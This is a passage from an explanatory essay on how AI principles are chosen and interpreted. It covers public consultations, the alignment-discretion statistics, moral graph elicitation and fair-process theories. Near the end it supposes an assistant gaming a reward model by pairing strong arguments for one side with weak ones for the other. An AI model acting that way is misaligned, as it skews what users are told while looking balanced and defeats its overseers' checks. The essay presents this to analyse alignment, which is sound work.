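In a different kind of exercise, reported in August 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to rank possible answers to difficult prompts, then compared their rankings with what its Model Spec recommended. The rankings mostly matched the Model Spec. Where they didn't, OpenAI adopted some changes to the document and rejected or postponed others. Testing principles against concrete answers can reveal problems that people wouldn't notice if they only read the text. But when people prefer an answer that the Model Spec rules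 out, someone still has to decide what that means, since the rule may be wrong or its wording may be unclear.

Anthropic consulted selected outside reviewers on the constitution it published in January 2026 instead of holding another public vote. Experts can examine a long document more closely than 1,000 people can in a short survey, but they don't represent the population. In both cases the company decided what to do with the advice, and the participants had no power to approve the final text or stop its use.

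### Who interprets the principles

Suppose the public has agreed on a list of principles. Somebody must still decide which of two answers follows them better. Buyl and colleagues call this latitude *alignment discretion* and compare it with the discretion of judges. They distinguish three cases:

- *Consensus*: at least one principle favours an answer and none favours the other.
- *Conflict*: at least one principle favours each answer.
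- *Indifference*: no principle favours either answer.

If a user asks about a headache, "take an aspirin" is more immediately helpful, but "see a doctor" better follows a principle of referring people to experts. Anyone who chooses between these answers is also ranking helpfulness against referral to experts, even if they don't think of it that way.

The researchers applied the 21 starting statements from Collective Constitutional AI to two datasets of human judgments, the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF. For each pair of answers, GPT-4o judged which one each principle favoured. The principles conflicted in about 15–20% of the pairs. In the rest, they agreed or favoured neither answer.

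When an annotator chose against a consensus of the principles, Buyl and colleagues called the choice arbitrary. These are the shares of arbitrary choices among the cases where there was a consensus and the annotator or model had a preference:

| Who chose | HH-RLHF | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 28.9% | 14.4% |
| Reward model based on Llama-3 8B | 21.8% | 13.6% |
| Llama-3 8B before RLHF | 66.1% | 48.2% |
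| Llama-3 8B after RLHF | 67.3% | 50.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 6.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.7% | 0.9% |

Calling some of these choices "arbitrary" is harsh, because the annotators may have had good reasons that the list of 21 principles omits. They had never seen the list, and Anthropic had largely let its annotators use their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful. The low figure for GPT-4o isn't evidence of unusual consistency, because the test compares GPT-4o's choices with its own interpretation of the principles.

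The researchers also inferred each annotator's priorities by fitting a weight $w_c$ to every principle $c$. When two principles conflict, the chance that the annotator sides with $c$ over $c'$ is $\sigma(w_c - w_{c'})$, which is the Bradley–Terry model applied to principles instead of answers. They found that a reward model trained on people's choices could closely reproduce their priorities, but that using it in RLHF might not pass those priorities on to the language model. A reward model that matches people's priorities therefore doesn't guarantee a language model that does, although the researchers tested the language models by asking which of two answers was better, and a model might do better when it writes answers itself.

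Newer models also resolve conflicts differently from one another. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Jifan Zhang and colleagues generated more than 300,000 scenarios that force a choice between two legitimate values, gave them to twelve leading models, and found substantial disagreement in over 70,000. Some disagreement between different companies' models is expected, because their developers wanted different things. But OpenAI's models are all subject to the same Model Spec, and they were much more likely to violate it in scenarios where they disagreed strongly with one another.

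Writing more principles doesn't remove this discretion. Buyl and colleagues point out that an extra principle may settle cases the others leave open, but it can also conflict with them. A more specific principle causes fewer conflicts but applies to fewer cases. Courts face the same problem and handle it by publishing their reasons, following precedents and allowing appeals. Annotators click on a choice without giving reasons, and training can spread the effects of that choice to millions of conversations before anyone reviews it.

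### Thick models of value

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) concludes that plain text is too loose a format for values. Suppose an assistant is instructed to "be helpful", and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. The assistant could give her the answers so that she passes, refuse so that she learns, or explain the concepts without solving the problems. The instruction doesn't specify how helpfulness relates to learning or honesty, so the model has to fill that in from its training. Adding "but be honest" may fix this case and change others in ways that nobody predicted.

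People can also write anything in plain text. Edelman and colleagues complain that public exercises collect political slogans, which may express a considered position or just loyalty to a group. They also criticize Collective Constitutional AI for statements such as "The AI should be fun", which give a model little guidance about when or how to be fun.

They recommend *thick models of value*, which impose a structure on what can count as a value without deciding which values people should hold. One approach requires a value to be part of living well, not only a means to something else. Another accepts a new value only if people can explain why it improves on an old one, for example by correcting an omission. This structure might help a system distinguish a change of mind that someone would endorse from one caused by pressure or addiction.

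The most developed example is *Moral Graph Elicitation*, by Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues. A language model interviews people about a difficult case, such as how a chatbot should advise a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It asks what they would pay attention to when choosing a response, such as whether the girl feels supported or has room to think for herself, and doesn't record whether they are "pro-life" or "pro-choice". Participants then judge whether someone who moved from one of these values to another would become wiser. The judgments form a graph, and values that many people regard as improvements rank highly. In a trial with 500 Americans, about 89% said the process represented them well, and a similar share thought the final graph was fair.

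Such interviews with the 100 people might show that some of the 60 want a plain verdict because evasive answers feel disrespectful, while some of the 40 want users to reach their own conclusions. People with either reason could support V, which respects the user's question and gives her time to think. Their original rankings couldn't have suggested this.

The structure also has drawbacks. A person who believes that abortion is wrong may feel that the interview has replaced her conviction with a vaguer value that her opponents can accept. Edelman and colleagues would reply that the interview is meant to uncover what lies behind the slogan, but in her case the slogan may be an accurate summary. Someone also has to decide which concerns are part of living well and which are only means to it. Edelman and colleagues give acquiring wealth as an example of a means, but a person who grew up poor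 might see financial security as part of a good life. They admit that thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few implementations. And when two values in a graph conflict in a new case, a model still has to interpret them.

### Fair process and its limits

If every format involves contestable choices, one way to justify them is by how people made them. Gabriel (2020) argued in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* that the main task is to find fair principles for AI that people can endorse on reflection despite their different moral beliefs, rather than to discover the true moral principles.

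In *A Matter of Principle?*, a talk on joint work with Geoff Keeling, Gabriel (2025) develops this into an account of what alignment is. Gabriel criticizes two common targets, following human intentions and being "helpful, honest and harmless". He argues that neither gives a system enough guidance when several parties are involved, and that their justification is of the wrong kind. A company might choose "helpful, honest and harmless" because it works well, but that doesn't justify the choice to everyone the system affects. Gabriel and Keeling argue that systems should instead be aligned with the principles that a fair process produces. Different processes can produce different principles for a hospital and a school.

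This gives the 40 a reason to accept V even if it isn't their first choice. They took part, others listened, and the 60 can justify the result to them. It also explains what is wrong with the developer imposing V after a private meeting. Although the assistant would behave the same way, the people it affects would have had no say.

LaCroix replies that such agreement addresses only one source of misalignment, the question of whose interests count. The objective can still be a poor proxy for what people agreed to, and those people may not be able to see what the system is doing. He also doubts that any real process is completely fair, because some participants have more power, expertise and information than others. A company that runs a consultation, for example, usually knows far more about its model than the public does.

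Suppose the 100 people adopt V after a fair discussion. The developer trains a reward model to check whether the assistant lays out considerations on both sides, and the reward model learns to count them. The assistant then earns a high score by listing three strong arguments for one side and three weak ones for the other. Few people would notice the bias, because the list looks balanced and each user sees only her own conversation.

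A defender of fair process can answer that a good process continues after the principles are chosen, and could give people the right to have independent auditors examine the assistant and to demand changes. LaCroix wants such institutions too, including audits, incident reports and ways for affected people to contest decisions. But the auditors would need their own test of whether a list of arguments is balanced, and the 60 and the 40 may disagree about which arguments are strong.
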